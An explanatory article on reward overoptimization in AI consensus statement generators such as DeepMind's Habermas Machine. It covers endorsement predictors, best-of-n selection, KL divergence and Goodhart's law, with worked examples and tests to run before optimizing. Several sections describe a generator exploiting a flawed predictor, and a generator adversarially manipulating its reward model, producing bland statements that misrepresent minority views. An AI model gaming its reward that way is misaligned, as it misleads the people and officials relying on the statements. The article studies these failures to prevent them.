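# Overoptimization of predicted endorsement in consensus statement generators

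## How a consensus statement generator is tuned on predicted approval

A consensus statement generator is a language model that takes a question and several people's written opinions on it, and writes a statement meant to win the group's agreement. Researchers have proposed such systems for citizens' assemblies and public consultations, where someone has to combine many people's views into a single text. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind, which described its first system in 2022 and a successor, the Habermas Machine, in 2024.

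Few participants would be willing to rate dozens of draft statements, so these systems use a second model, the endorsement predictor, to estimate how much a particular person would agree with a particular statement. This estimate, for one person or combined over the group, is the statement's *predicted approval*. *Actual approval* is the agreement people report when they read and rate the statement. The system searches for statements with high predicted approval, and people tend to like the results as long as the predictor is roughly right. Overoptimization occurs when further search keeps raising predicted approval while actual approval stalls or drops.

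### The 2022 pipeline

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They recruited people in the UK, put them into online groups of four or five, and gave them political questions to answer in a short paragraph. One question was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?", and three of the answers went like this. The first participant thought the higher limits fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits, because fast driving pollutes more, spreads rubber dust from tyres, kills people and saves little time. The third found the limits mainly fine and liked the reductions around local schools and parks. (Three opinions from a group of four or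 five is no slip. The researchers sometimes left out one or two without telling anyone, so that the models would see inputs of different sizes.)

The generator's prompt presents the question and the opinions as the work of a citizens' jury and ends where the jury's consensus view should begin. The generator completes the prompt 16 times. Sampling is random, and the software shuffles the opinions each time, so the 16 candidates can differ in position as well as wording.

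Before any of this, the researchers had put the generator through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good output so that the model produces similar text. The examples were statements that earlier versions of the system had written and that participants had rated highly for quality. (The main text gives the cut-off as an average of 6 out of 7, but the appendix gives it as 5 for the training data.) The researchers deliberately ignored agreement ratings at this stage so that the candidates would cover a range of stances. Fine-tuning therefore mostly teaches the generator to write a clear statement, and the next step is to find one that the particular group will endorse.

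That step uses a reward model, which researchers train on human judgments to score how much people would like a given text. An ordinary reward model predicts the taste of raters in general. The one used here, the endorsement predictor, takes the question, one candidate statement and one participant's opinion, and scores how likely that participant is to agree with the statement. With three opinions and 16 candidates, it runs 48 times. Its only information about each participant is the paragraph they typed. The third participant's paragraph on speed limits has two sentences, and the predictor must estimate from those how that person would react to anything a candidate might contain.

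A formula from welfare economics then combines the individual scores into one score for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalizes inequality. With $\alpha = 0$ it is the plain average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest scores weigh more, until at infinity only the least satisfied person counts; they call that version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. (At exactly $\alpha = 1$ the expression breaks down, and the $n$th root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

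Suppose the predictor gives ratings of 6, 4 and 7 to a statement that leaves speed limits alone, and 5, 5 and 6 to one that lowers them only in built-up areas. The first statement has the higher average, 5.67 to 5.33, but the second wins under the Rawlsian rule, which compares the lowest ratings, 5 to 4. The main system uses the average. In a separate test, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to participants' ratings.

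Participants receive the candidate with the highest group score. They rate their agreement with it on a 7-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neutral" (4) to "strongly agree" (7), and rate the quality of the writing separately. In the speed-limit example, the winner opens with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then calls for stricter enforcement near schools and other places with many pedestrians, and for more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. Bakker and colleagues report no ratings for this statement. During training, the researchers used agreement ratings to train the predictor and high quality ratings to select new examples for the generator. They ran this cycle twice.

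### Selection, reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law

Keeping the top-scoring statement out of 16 is best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs, scores them all, and keeps the best. It doesn't change the generator, and a larger n optimizes the score more strongly.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator instead. The model writes a statement, the reward model scores it, and training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of text, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how chatbot developers usually apply the same method. People compare several answers to the same question, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Bakker and colleagues preferred selection partly because it let them change the group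 formula without retraining. They also cite earlier work in which selection did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

Their system still applies a little of the second kind of pressure. In the second round, participants rated statements that had already ranked first on predicted approval, and those with good quality ratings became training examples for the generator. This could shift the generator somewhat toward statements the predictor scores highly, even without reinforcement learning.

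Either method runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize it. Each predicted score is the person's real reaction plus some error, so selecting the highest of 16 scores favors both real appeal and errors that raise the score. If the errors are small and the candidates few, appeal dominates. A wider search finds more statements that rank highly because of error. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can lead the generator to wording that it would almost never have sampled before.

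A small experiment suggests that generating more candidate statements does not necessarily produce a better one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests a Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with different numbers of candidates. It scores the statements by "egalitarian perplexity", which is computed by a language model and meant to capture how well a statement suits the person it suits least; lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with fifty, and between about 17 and 20 for the numbers in between. No participants rated these statements, so the experiment does not show how the number of candidates affects actual approval.

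### What the Habermas Machine changed

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024, naming it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about how communication leads to mutual understanding. Like the 2022 predictor, its "personalized reward model" scores one candidate statement based on one person's opinion. Unlike the 2022 system, it then converts the scores into a predicted ranking of the candidates for each person and picks the winner through a simulated ranked-choice election.

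*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay on the system by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), explains the move away from averaging. Averaging treats one person's 6 as equal to another's, and it gives an advantage to anyone who exaggerates. Rankings also offer some protection against the predictor's mistakes, because a wildly inflated score for one person can only lift a statement to the top of that person's list. They don't protect against errors that favour the same statement across the whole group.

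The other change is a second round. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the system runs its simulated election four times, each time on 16 new candidates, and gives the group the four winners. Participants rank these and then write critiques of the one that wins. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements for another vote. At the end, people choose between the first winner and the revised one. Participants therefore vote in a real election, but only after the simulated ones have reduced the opening round's 64 statements to four.

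That makes the predictor very important. When the DeepMind researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how highly people endorsed the statements. Newer designs rely on prediction even more. *Habermolt* (2026) keeps the single winning statement and the ranked vote, but an AI agent represents each participant. The agents can also submit candidate statements, and their rankings determine the winner.

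### Two different failures

Predicted approval can differ from actual approval. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which used the DeepMind mediator, defines the mediator's objective as the average payoff that participants get from the final statement, where each payoff depends on that person's own preferences. No system has access to those preferences, so it has to estimate them from a paragraph of text. Tessler and colleagues think it unlikely that any model will predict participants perfectly, and they worry about errors that all go in the same direction. For instance, a predictor may do worse for people who write in non-standard English, or for people unlike those in its training data. In the speed-limit case, it might have learned that people who are content with current limits like statements that begin by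 endorsing them. It would then predict a high score for the third participant, who might actually be put off by the call for public education further down. Collecting ratings from participants would expose this kind of mistake.

The other failure occurs when participants do approve of a statement, but it does not represent the group or says little of substance. Ratings would not expose this failure, because approval was supposed to show that the statement did both. Suppose all three participants had agreed with the speed-limit statement. Two of them had asked for lower limits somewhere, but the statement calls current limits appropriate. It includes the second participant's reasons for lowering them only as topics for an education campaign that nobody had proposed. A council that relied on this statement would misunderstand what the group thinks, even if the ratings were sincere. A more accurate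 predictor would not help, since it would only find such statements more reliably.

A starker example printed in the 2022 paper comes from a group of five who were asked whether the government should subsidize house prices. Four were in favour, some with conditions, and one was firmly opposed. The selected statement added an opening sentence to one participant's opinion and copied the rest word for word, including the phrase "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." In another example, the selected statement opposed banning smoking in the home. Three participants rated it 5, 7 and 7, and the one who had wanted a ban rated it 3. The average of 5.5 looks like agreement. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody might present such a statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

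Tessler and colleagues also admit that they do not know exactly why people prefer their system's statements. The statements received more "excellent quality" ratings than the alternatives, so part of their advantage may be better writing. Participants whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed with the statements less than the others did, which is evidence that the system does not just produce pleasant text that would suit anyone. That evidence comes from groups of five, though. For much larger groups, Tessler and colleagues expect that optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". When a statement has to satisfy a thousand people, committing them to nothing is an easy way to avoid objections.

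Representation is also hard to guarantee for any single group. The *Science* article reported that minority opinions influence the winning statement, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this is an average over the experiments, and the minority in a particular group may not be represented at all.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation understood as people reasoning freely with one another. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never wanted deliberation to have consensus as its goal. If Volpe is right, a high approval rating was the wrong target from the start, even when it is accurate and the statement is fair to everyone. Most researchers who build these systems would not reject consensus as a goal. Tessler and colleagues treat common ground as worth finding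 and ask how to find it fairly, so they need evidence about a statement's text as well as its ratings.

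## Training the endorsement predictor and finding its blind spots

The training data for the 2022 predictor came from online sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, in which each group worked through four questions. Participants had five minutes to type an opinion of 10 to 200 words, and the software blocked pasting so that they would write their own. They then rated six candidate statements. The generator did not always see everyone's opinion, so the data include statements that leave out a participant's view as well as statements that accommodate it.

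### From ratings to pairs

Participants rated every statement twice, in two different random orders, and Bakker and colleagues used the repeats to find people who answered carelessly. For each person they computed a version of Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two sets of ratings agree and here counts near misses as partial agreement. It equals 1 when the ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The scores formed two groups separated at about 0.6, and the researchers dropped everyone below that. This left 1,028 of the 1,524 people who had contributed training data.

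One person's ratings of six statements on a question give 15 pairs of statements. The researchers discarded every pair whose ratings were one point apart or less, and for the rest they recorded which statement the person preferred. This gave 6,639 pairs in the first round of data collection and 3,795 in the second. They trained the final predictor on all 10,434.

The predictor is another copy of Chinchilla, with an extra layer that outputs the score, written $r(q, o, s)$ for question $q$, opinion $o$ and statement $s$. Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. For pairs of statements the standard form is

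$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,o,\,s^+,\,s^-)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(q,o,s^+) - r(q,o,s^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $s^+$ is the statement the person preferred and $s^-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the person prefers $s^+$. If $s^+$ scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If $s^+$ scores one point lower, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes harder to reverse the order.

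Bakker and colleagues stopped training before the predictor had completed one pass through the data, because it had already begun to overfit. Six statements yield 15 pairs, with each statement appearing in five, so the predictor trains on most statements several times in less than one pass. The 10,434 pairs therefore contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

They then tested the predictor on questions it had not trained on, counting how often it picked the statement that the person had rated higher. For comparison they used six simple rules. Five of these pick the statement whose wording is most similar to the person's own opinion, according to various standard measures of text similarity. The other always picks the longest statement. The predictors from both rounds beat all six rules, and the second predictor was about 1% more accurate than the first. (The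 researchers plot the accuracies without stating them. Each predictor had only one training run, so a difference of 1% could easily be luck.)

Picking the longest statement is a useful baseline because it ignores both the question and the person. A predictor could match its accuracy using length alone, and reward models are known to pick up such stylistic cues. The similarity rules guard against a different shortcut, favouring statements that echo the participant's words.

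### The missing close calls

Suppose a participant rates the six statements 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2. Eight of the 15 pairs survive the filter, and each contains one statement rated 5 or 6 and one rated 2 or 3. The filter removes all six pairs among the good statements. The predictor can therefore learn from this participant to tell good statements from bad ones, but it gets no direct evidence about which good statement they like best. A system that searches 16 candidates from a fine-tuned generator will often have to choose between good statements.

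Bakker and colleagues also tried removing only exact ties. The stricter filter made training faster and the predictor better, even on evaluation data that still contained one-point differences. A person may rate the same statement 5 and then 6 a few minutes later, so pairs that differed by one point probably carried more noise than information. But the evaluation data mixed close comparisons with easy ones, and the researchers give no separate accuracy for pairs in which the person liked both statements.

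The predictor's errors on the highest-scoring candidates may matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on general language-model training, argues on theoretical grounds that errors among high-scoring responses do far more damage than errors among low-scoring ones. When the reward model was inaccurate for high-scoring responses, results looked acceptable under light optimization but collapsed as training moved the model further from its starting point. This makes sense because optimization moves away from low-scoring responses early and then selects among high-scoring ones.

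The filters also gave people with strong and varied reactions much more influence over the predictor than people who found everything tolerable or everything objectionable. Someone who rates all six statements 5 or 6 contributes no pairs, and neither does someone who rates them all 1 or 2. The reliability check is also more likely to exclude both, because kappa discounts matches that chance would produce, and chance produces many when a person's ratings barely vary. As a rough estimate, if all 1,028 reliable participants had rated six statements on four questions, they would have produced about 61,700 pairs, about 49,000 of them on the 80% of questions set aside for training. The predictor was trained on about a fifth as many as that 49,000, though the true share is higher because some sessions must have been incomplete.

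### Comparing scores between people

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same person and question. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't ensure that a score of 5 means the same thing for two different people. Bakker and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that scores are comparable between people when they combine them into a group total.

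Whether this matters depends on how the system combines the ratings. If the predictor scored everything three points higher for the second participant in the speed-limit example, the ratings for leaving the limits alone would go from 6, 4 and 7 to 6, 7 and 7, and those for lowering them in built-up areas from 5, 5 and 6 to 5, 8 and 6. Both averages would rise by one point, so leaving the limits alone would still have the higher average by the same margin. But the Rawlsian rule would switch from the lower limits to the existing ones, whose lowest rating would now be 6 against 5, although nobody's preferences had changed.

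*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the same problem for groups of reward models. Each model can add its own constant to its scores for a given prompt, which makes the minimum or median across the models meaningless. The paper proposes a small penalty, proportional to $(r^+ + r^-)^2$, that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This would probably stop the constants from drifting in an endorsement predictor too. But it would also centre everyone's scores on zero, including those of a person who dislikes every candidate, whom the Rawlsian rule is supposed to protect. To learn how satisfied people are, a predictor has to train on the ratings themselves, or on something else that preserves their level.

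Arbitrary levels might help explain an odd result in Bakker and colleagues' test, which found no reliable difference between the rules overall. In the only comparison that stood out from chance, statements chosen for the highest average left the least satisfied person happier than statements chosen for the highest minimum. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raises the lowest ratings, so all the rules produce similar outcomes. That would explain a tie better than a reversal. If the levels are partly arbitrary, the Rawlsian rule will sometimes misidentify the least satisfied person, and it could then do worse than the average at raising the lowest rating. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

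The average has its own weakness, because it gives more influence to people whose scores are more spread out. Under this loss, a wide spread means the predictor is confident about what someone prefers, not that they care more, since a pair rated 7 and 1 enters the training data in the same form as a pair rated 7 and 5. A participant who writes a blunt paragraph may therefore outweigh one who writes a vague one. The Habermas Machine avoids both problems by switching to rankings.

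### Ordering the candidates for one question

A predictor can agree well with people's ratings overall and still be poor at choosing between statements on the same topic. For example, a predictor might give every statement about repairing potholes the same high score and every statement about abortion the same low score. Its scores would correlate with actual ratings because people agree more readily about potholes, but they would be useless for choosing a statement on either topic.

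In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how large this gap can be. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four reasonable responses to each. GPT-5, as the judge, scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the dataset. The correlation across all responses was 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough to use. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

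Landesberg then had the judge choose a response for each prompt and calculated the "recovery":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best possible choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

where each term is an average reference score. The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, and guessing would have managed about 25%. Most of the variation in scores lay between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), so agreement about which prompts had good answers could hide a lot of disagreement about which answer was best.

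Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, recovery on those two-way choices rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But direct comparison is not a dependable fix, because it did worse than scoring in a stricter test, which used four candidates and accounted for all the extra comparisons.

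Only part of this seems to apply to the 2022 predictor. It outputs a continuous score, so ties should be rare. Its reported accuracy comes from pairs that share a person and a question, so differences between questions cannot inflate it as they inflate a correlation. Easy pairs can still inflate it, however. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at separating the four reasonable responses. Bakker and colleagues tested their predictor on statements from an experiment that compared their full system with weaker generators, including versions of Chinchilla without fine-tuning. In use, the predictor chooses among 16 samples from one fine-tuned generator, which are likely to be harder to tell apart.

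The closest match to that situation in Landesberg is a pilot in which one model wrote all the responses to a prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot used only 24 prompts and took its reference scores from another language model, so it is weak evidence about the size of the problem.

Better judges recover more of the possible gain. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. Landesberg estimates that a selector needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half the gain when choosing among four candidates. Choosing a consensus statement, unlike choosing a chatbot answer, means combining several people's scores. This will cancel some of the predictor's errors if they are unrelated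 across participants, but not errors that the scores share.

Accuracy is even less informative when the predictor will guide reinforcement learning. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark accuracy predicts well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection, but it is necessary and not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Landesberg's results, because a benchmark can identify the better of two reward models without showing how much either would gain. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark results to train the same language model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving on independent tests in one run, while its performance collapsed in the other.

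*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation: ordinary accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally harmful, but some errors are harmless to training or even help it. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually tracked the trained model's performance better, though the relationship could still be weak. No measurement of the predictor alone seems able to guarantee a good result.

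### Predicting approval by prompting

Collecting ratings is expensive, and the 2022 study cost about £46,000. Several later systems skip this step and prompt an existing language model to stand in for the participant.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tests perhaps the simplest version. The data come from 42 people who wrote their opinions on abortion and rated five other statements on a 5-point scale. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a person's opinion together with an instruction to paraphrase it. The software then calculates how probable the model finds each of the five statements as that paraphrase:

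$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \log p(a_k \mid \text{opinion}, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are the statement's tokens (words or pieces of words), and dividing by $M$ keeps long statements from scoring lower just because they are long. For each person, the researchers computed Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, between the five scores and the five ratings. This measure is appropriate because it depends only on how one person orders statements on one question. The correlation was positive, but the researchers called it "still somewhat low". It was even lower when the model was given only the last quarter, half or three-quarters of each opinion, so longer opinions would probably help.

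The weak correlation is unsurprising because people often agree with statements that would be poor paraphrases of what they wrote, and a statement can reuse most of a person's wording while recommending the opposite. The model does at least respond to the words that matter. In a separate check, the researchers told it that a user favoured stricter gun control and swapped "less" for "more" in a sentence about how strict background checks should be. The user's opinion affected the probability of the swapped word much more than the probabilities of the surrounding words.

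The earlier experiment that found no steady benefit from generating more candidates used the same kind of score in its measure, "egalitarian perplexity". That result is therefore only as reliable as this predictor. The measure also compares scores between people, but nothing ensures that one person's scores are on the same level as another's.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give GPT-4o a person's text and a statement, and ask it directly for a rating of the person's agreement from 1 ("No agreement") to 6 ("Perfect match"). Their system uses these predictions to produce a set of statements that represents a population proportionally. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, which avoids most of the ties that hampered Landesberg's judge. Because the same described scale is used for everyone,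 the scores also indicate an absolute level of agreement, which a pairwise loss does not provide. However, GPT-4o may not apply the scale evenly.

During development the researchers noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably. They added a second request, for how many of the person's specific points the statement contains, and combined the two answers:

$$\text{score} = \text{agreement} - c \cdot \frac{6 - \text{specificity}}{5}$$

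With $c = 1$, the value they used, a platitude with an agreement of 5.5 and a specificity of 1 scores 4.5, slightly less than the 4.6 for a more detailed statement with an agreement of 5 and a specificity of 4. The adjustment is sensible, but the score is no longer purely a prediction of approval. It also reflects the designers' view of how much detail a statement should have, and some participants might prefer the platitude.

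Boehmer and colleagues checked the scores against votes from an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents voted on one another's comments. For each of 51 people who had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes, they sampled five upvoted and five downvoted comments. The upvoted comments had the higher average score for 84% of these people. This test is easier than it sounds because averaging over five comments hides many individual mistakes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for everyone, 84% on averages of five corresponds to about 67% on single pairs. The test also only compares comments a person liked with comments they disliked, so it doesn't show how well the scores distinguish between two good statements.

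The same researchers built a second predictor, which has GPT-4o reason step by step before giving a rating, and used it to evaluate the finished statements. The original predictor would have favoured their system, which had selected statements that scored well on it. Both predictors got 84% of the voters right, but their estimates of how strongly each voter preferred the upvoted comments barely correlated (0.13). Two predictors can thus look equally accurate but make different errors, so one can help catch statements that exploit the other's errors. However, both run on GPT-4o, so they may share some blind spots.

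Tessler and colleagues' worry that some groups get worse predictions has some support. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven open reward models with American survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to favour the same groups, and prompting them to adopt a group's perspective did not remove the bias. These were ordinary reward models that had not seen an individual's opinion, so an endorsement predictor may do better, but its overall accuracy would not show whether it does.

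### Tests to run before optimizing

All of these tests need some ratings from people, but none requires optimizing the generator first.

- Test on the choices the system will actually face. For a few dozen new questions, have participants rate many candidates from the generator that will be in use, and leave out obviously bad statements that would flatter the predictor.
- Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the person rated both statements 5 or higher. Have people rate some statements twice, since no predictor can be expected to match a person's ratings better than that person does.
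- Let the predictor choose a winner for each group, and calculate how much of the possible gain in the group's actual ratings it recovers. Landesberg's threshold of about 0.4 for the within-question correlation is a reasonable first guide, but it comes from chatbot answers and a choice among four.
- Compare the predictor with the rule that picks the longest statement. Then give it a different participant's opinion and see whether accuracy drops. If it barely does, the predictor has learned what people like in general and very little about the person.
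- Reverse the position of a statement by changing a word or two, and check that the scores of supporters and opponents move in opposite directions.
- Before using the Rawlsian rule, check that people with low predicted scores really do give lower ratings than people with high ones. A predictor trained only on pairs has no particular reason to pass.
- Break the results down by group, including people who write very little, people who write in non-standard English and people who hold the minority view on a question.
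- Keep a second predictor out of the optimization, preferably one built on a different language model, and use it to check the statements that the first one selects.

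## Choosing how hard to optimize: best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

A predictor that passes these tests still makes mistakes, and the harm they do depends on how hard the system searches for high scores. How hard it searches depends on n in best-of-n selection and on the length and settings of training in reinforcement learning, so researchers use a measure they can calculate for either method.

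### Measuring the amount of optimization

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from those of the reference model, which is the generator before optimization. For one question and one set of opinions it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the probability that the reference model writes statement $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the optimized system delivers it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

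Best-of-n selection has a simple formula. Rank everything the reference model might write by predicted approval, and let $u$ be the share of its output that scores below a given statement. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

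The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much sampling but only triples the divergence. The result doesn't depend on the predictor's quality, because only the ranking matters.

The formula assumes that no two samples tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values. The formula is close to the true divergence when n is far below the number of possible outputs. With few possible outputs, the true divergence levels off as n grows, but the formula keeps rising. A generator that writes whole paragraphs rarely produces the same one twice, so the formula should be close for consensus statements.

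Selection also has a built-in limit that reinforcement learning lacks: it can make a given statement at most n times as likely as before.

### When the errors are only noise

Suppose the group's actual approval of the generator's statements and the predictor's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 7-point scale. Predicted approval then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} = 0.71$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected statement's predicted approval is about 1.25 points above the mean. Only half the variance in the predictions comes from real differences between statements, so its actual approval is on average only about 0.62 points above the mean.

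Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is the true value and $Z$ is the error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

when $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normal. The fraction at the end is one half in the example, and it is the same for a high score as for a middling one. A wider search therefore always helps, though by less and less: the real gain is 0.36 points with 4 candidates, 0.62 with 16 and 1.15 with 1,000. (At 1,000 the promised gain is 2.29 points. If the average statement rates 5, that is past the top of the scale, so the normal model must fail somewhere before then.)

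The same arithmetic shows that prediction errors shared across the group raise the predicted gain from selection and lower the actual gain, compared with independent errors. Suppose the error for each of five people has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the error in the group average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ points, and the best of 16 statements has a predicted gain of 1.19 points and an actual gain of 0.66. If the predictor instead overrates confident prose by the same amount for everyone, the standard deviation of the error in the average stays at 1 point. The predicted gain is then 1.97 points and the actual gain is 0.39.

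For a group of $m$ people, the variance of the error in the average score is $\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{individual}}^2/m$. With a thousand participants, the second term almost disappears but the first is unchanged, so consulting more people does not reduce errors that the predictor makes about everyone. Some shared error seems likely, since a single model produces all the scores and reads the same statement each time. Independent errors also cancel less under the Rawlsian rule, because it uses only the lowest score. If all five people agree equally with the statement, the error in the lowest score has a standard deviation of 0.67 points, compared with 0.45 for the average.

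### When a rare statement exploits the predictor

Other errors make a wider search harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a generator has only three possible outputs. For consensus statements, these might be a good compromise, a mediocre one, and an odd statement containing something the predictor overrates.

| Output | Probability | Actual approval | Predicted approval |
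|---|---|---|---|
| Good compromise | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre compromise | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

This predictor fails only on the one output in fifty that it ranks first. On ordinary samples, its scores correlate at 0.88 with actual approval, about twice the level Landesberg suggests for choosing among four candidates, and it orders 92% of the pairs correctly.

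Gans uses the example to study reinforcement learning, which ends up producing the exploit every time if it optimizes hard enough. Best-of-n selection gets there as well. The exploit wins whenever it appears among the n samples, which has probability $1-0.98^n$. The mediocre statement wins only if all n samples are mediocre, and otherwise the good one wins. Expected actual approval is therefore

$$0.4 + 0.5\cdot 0.98^n - 0.3\cdot 0.49^n$$

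The last term shrinks quickly because a few samples are enough to find a good compromise, while the middle term shrinks slowly as the exploit becomes harder to avoid. Approval peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onward it is lower than with no selection.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Noise only: promised gain | Noise only: real gain | Exploit: predicted approval | Exploit: actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
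| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

(The noise columns are in points on the 7-point scale, and the exploit columns run from 0 to 1. With only three outputs, the KL formula overstates the divergence in the exploit example. The exact value at n = 16 is 1.01 nats, and it can never pass log 50, or 3.91.)

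In the example with normal noise, a higher prediction always means higher expected approval, even if the prediction is exaggerated. In Gans's example, this holds up to a score of 0.62 and then reverses, since a score of 0.64 means the statement is the worst of the three. A wider search selects statements with higher predicted scores, so actual approval falls once the search regularly finds statements scoring above 0.62. Predicted approval keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the fall.

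Gao and colleagues classify such failures using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise, and *extremal* Goodhart is failure at unusually high scores. As an example of extremal Goodhart, they describe a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In *causal* Goodhart, the predictor relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, which in these experiments would look much like noise. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the generator deliberately manipulates the predictor, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

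The rule can also fail when the noise isn't normally distributed. If a predictor is usually accurate but occasionally makes an enormous error, the highest scores will mostly come from those errors, and the real gain from selection can shrink back towards zero as n grows.

### Curves measured against a gold model

Finding out which pattern real reward models follow requires measuring the true value of outputs at many levels of optimization. Human ratings would make this very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general chatbot instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the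 rest. These smaller models were the proxies, corresponding to the endorsement predictor. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

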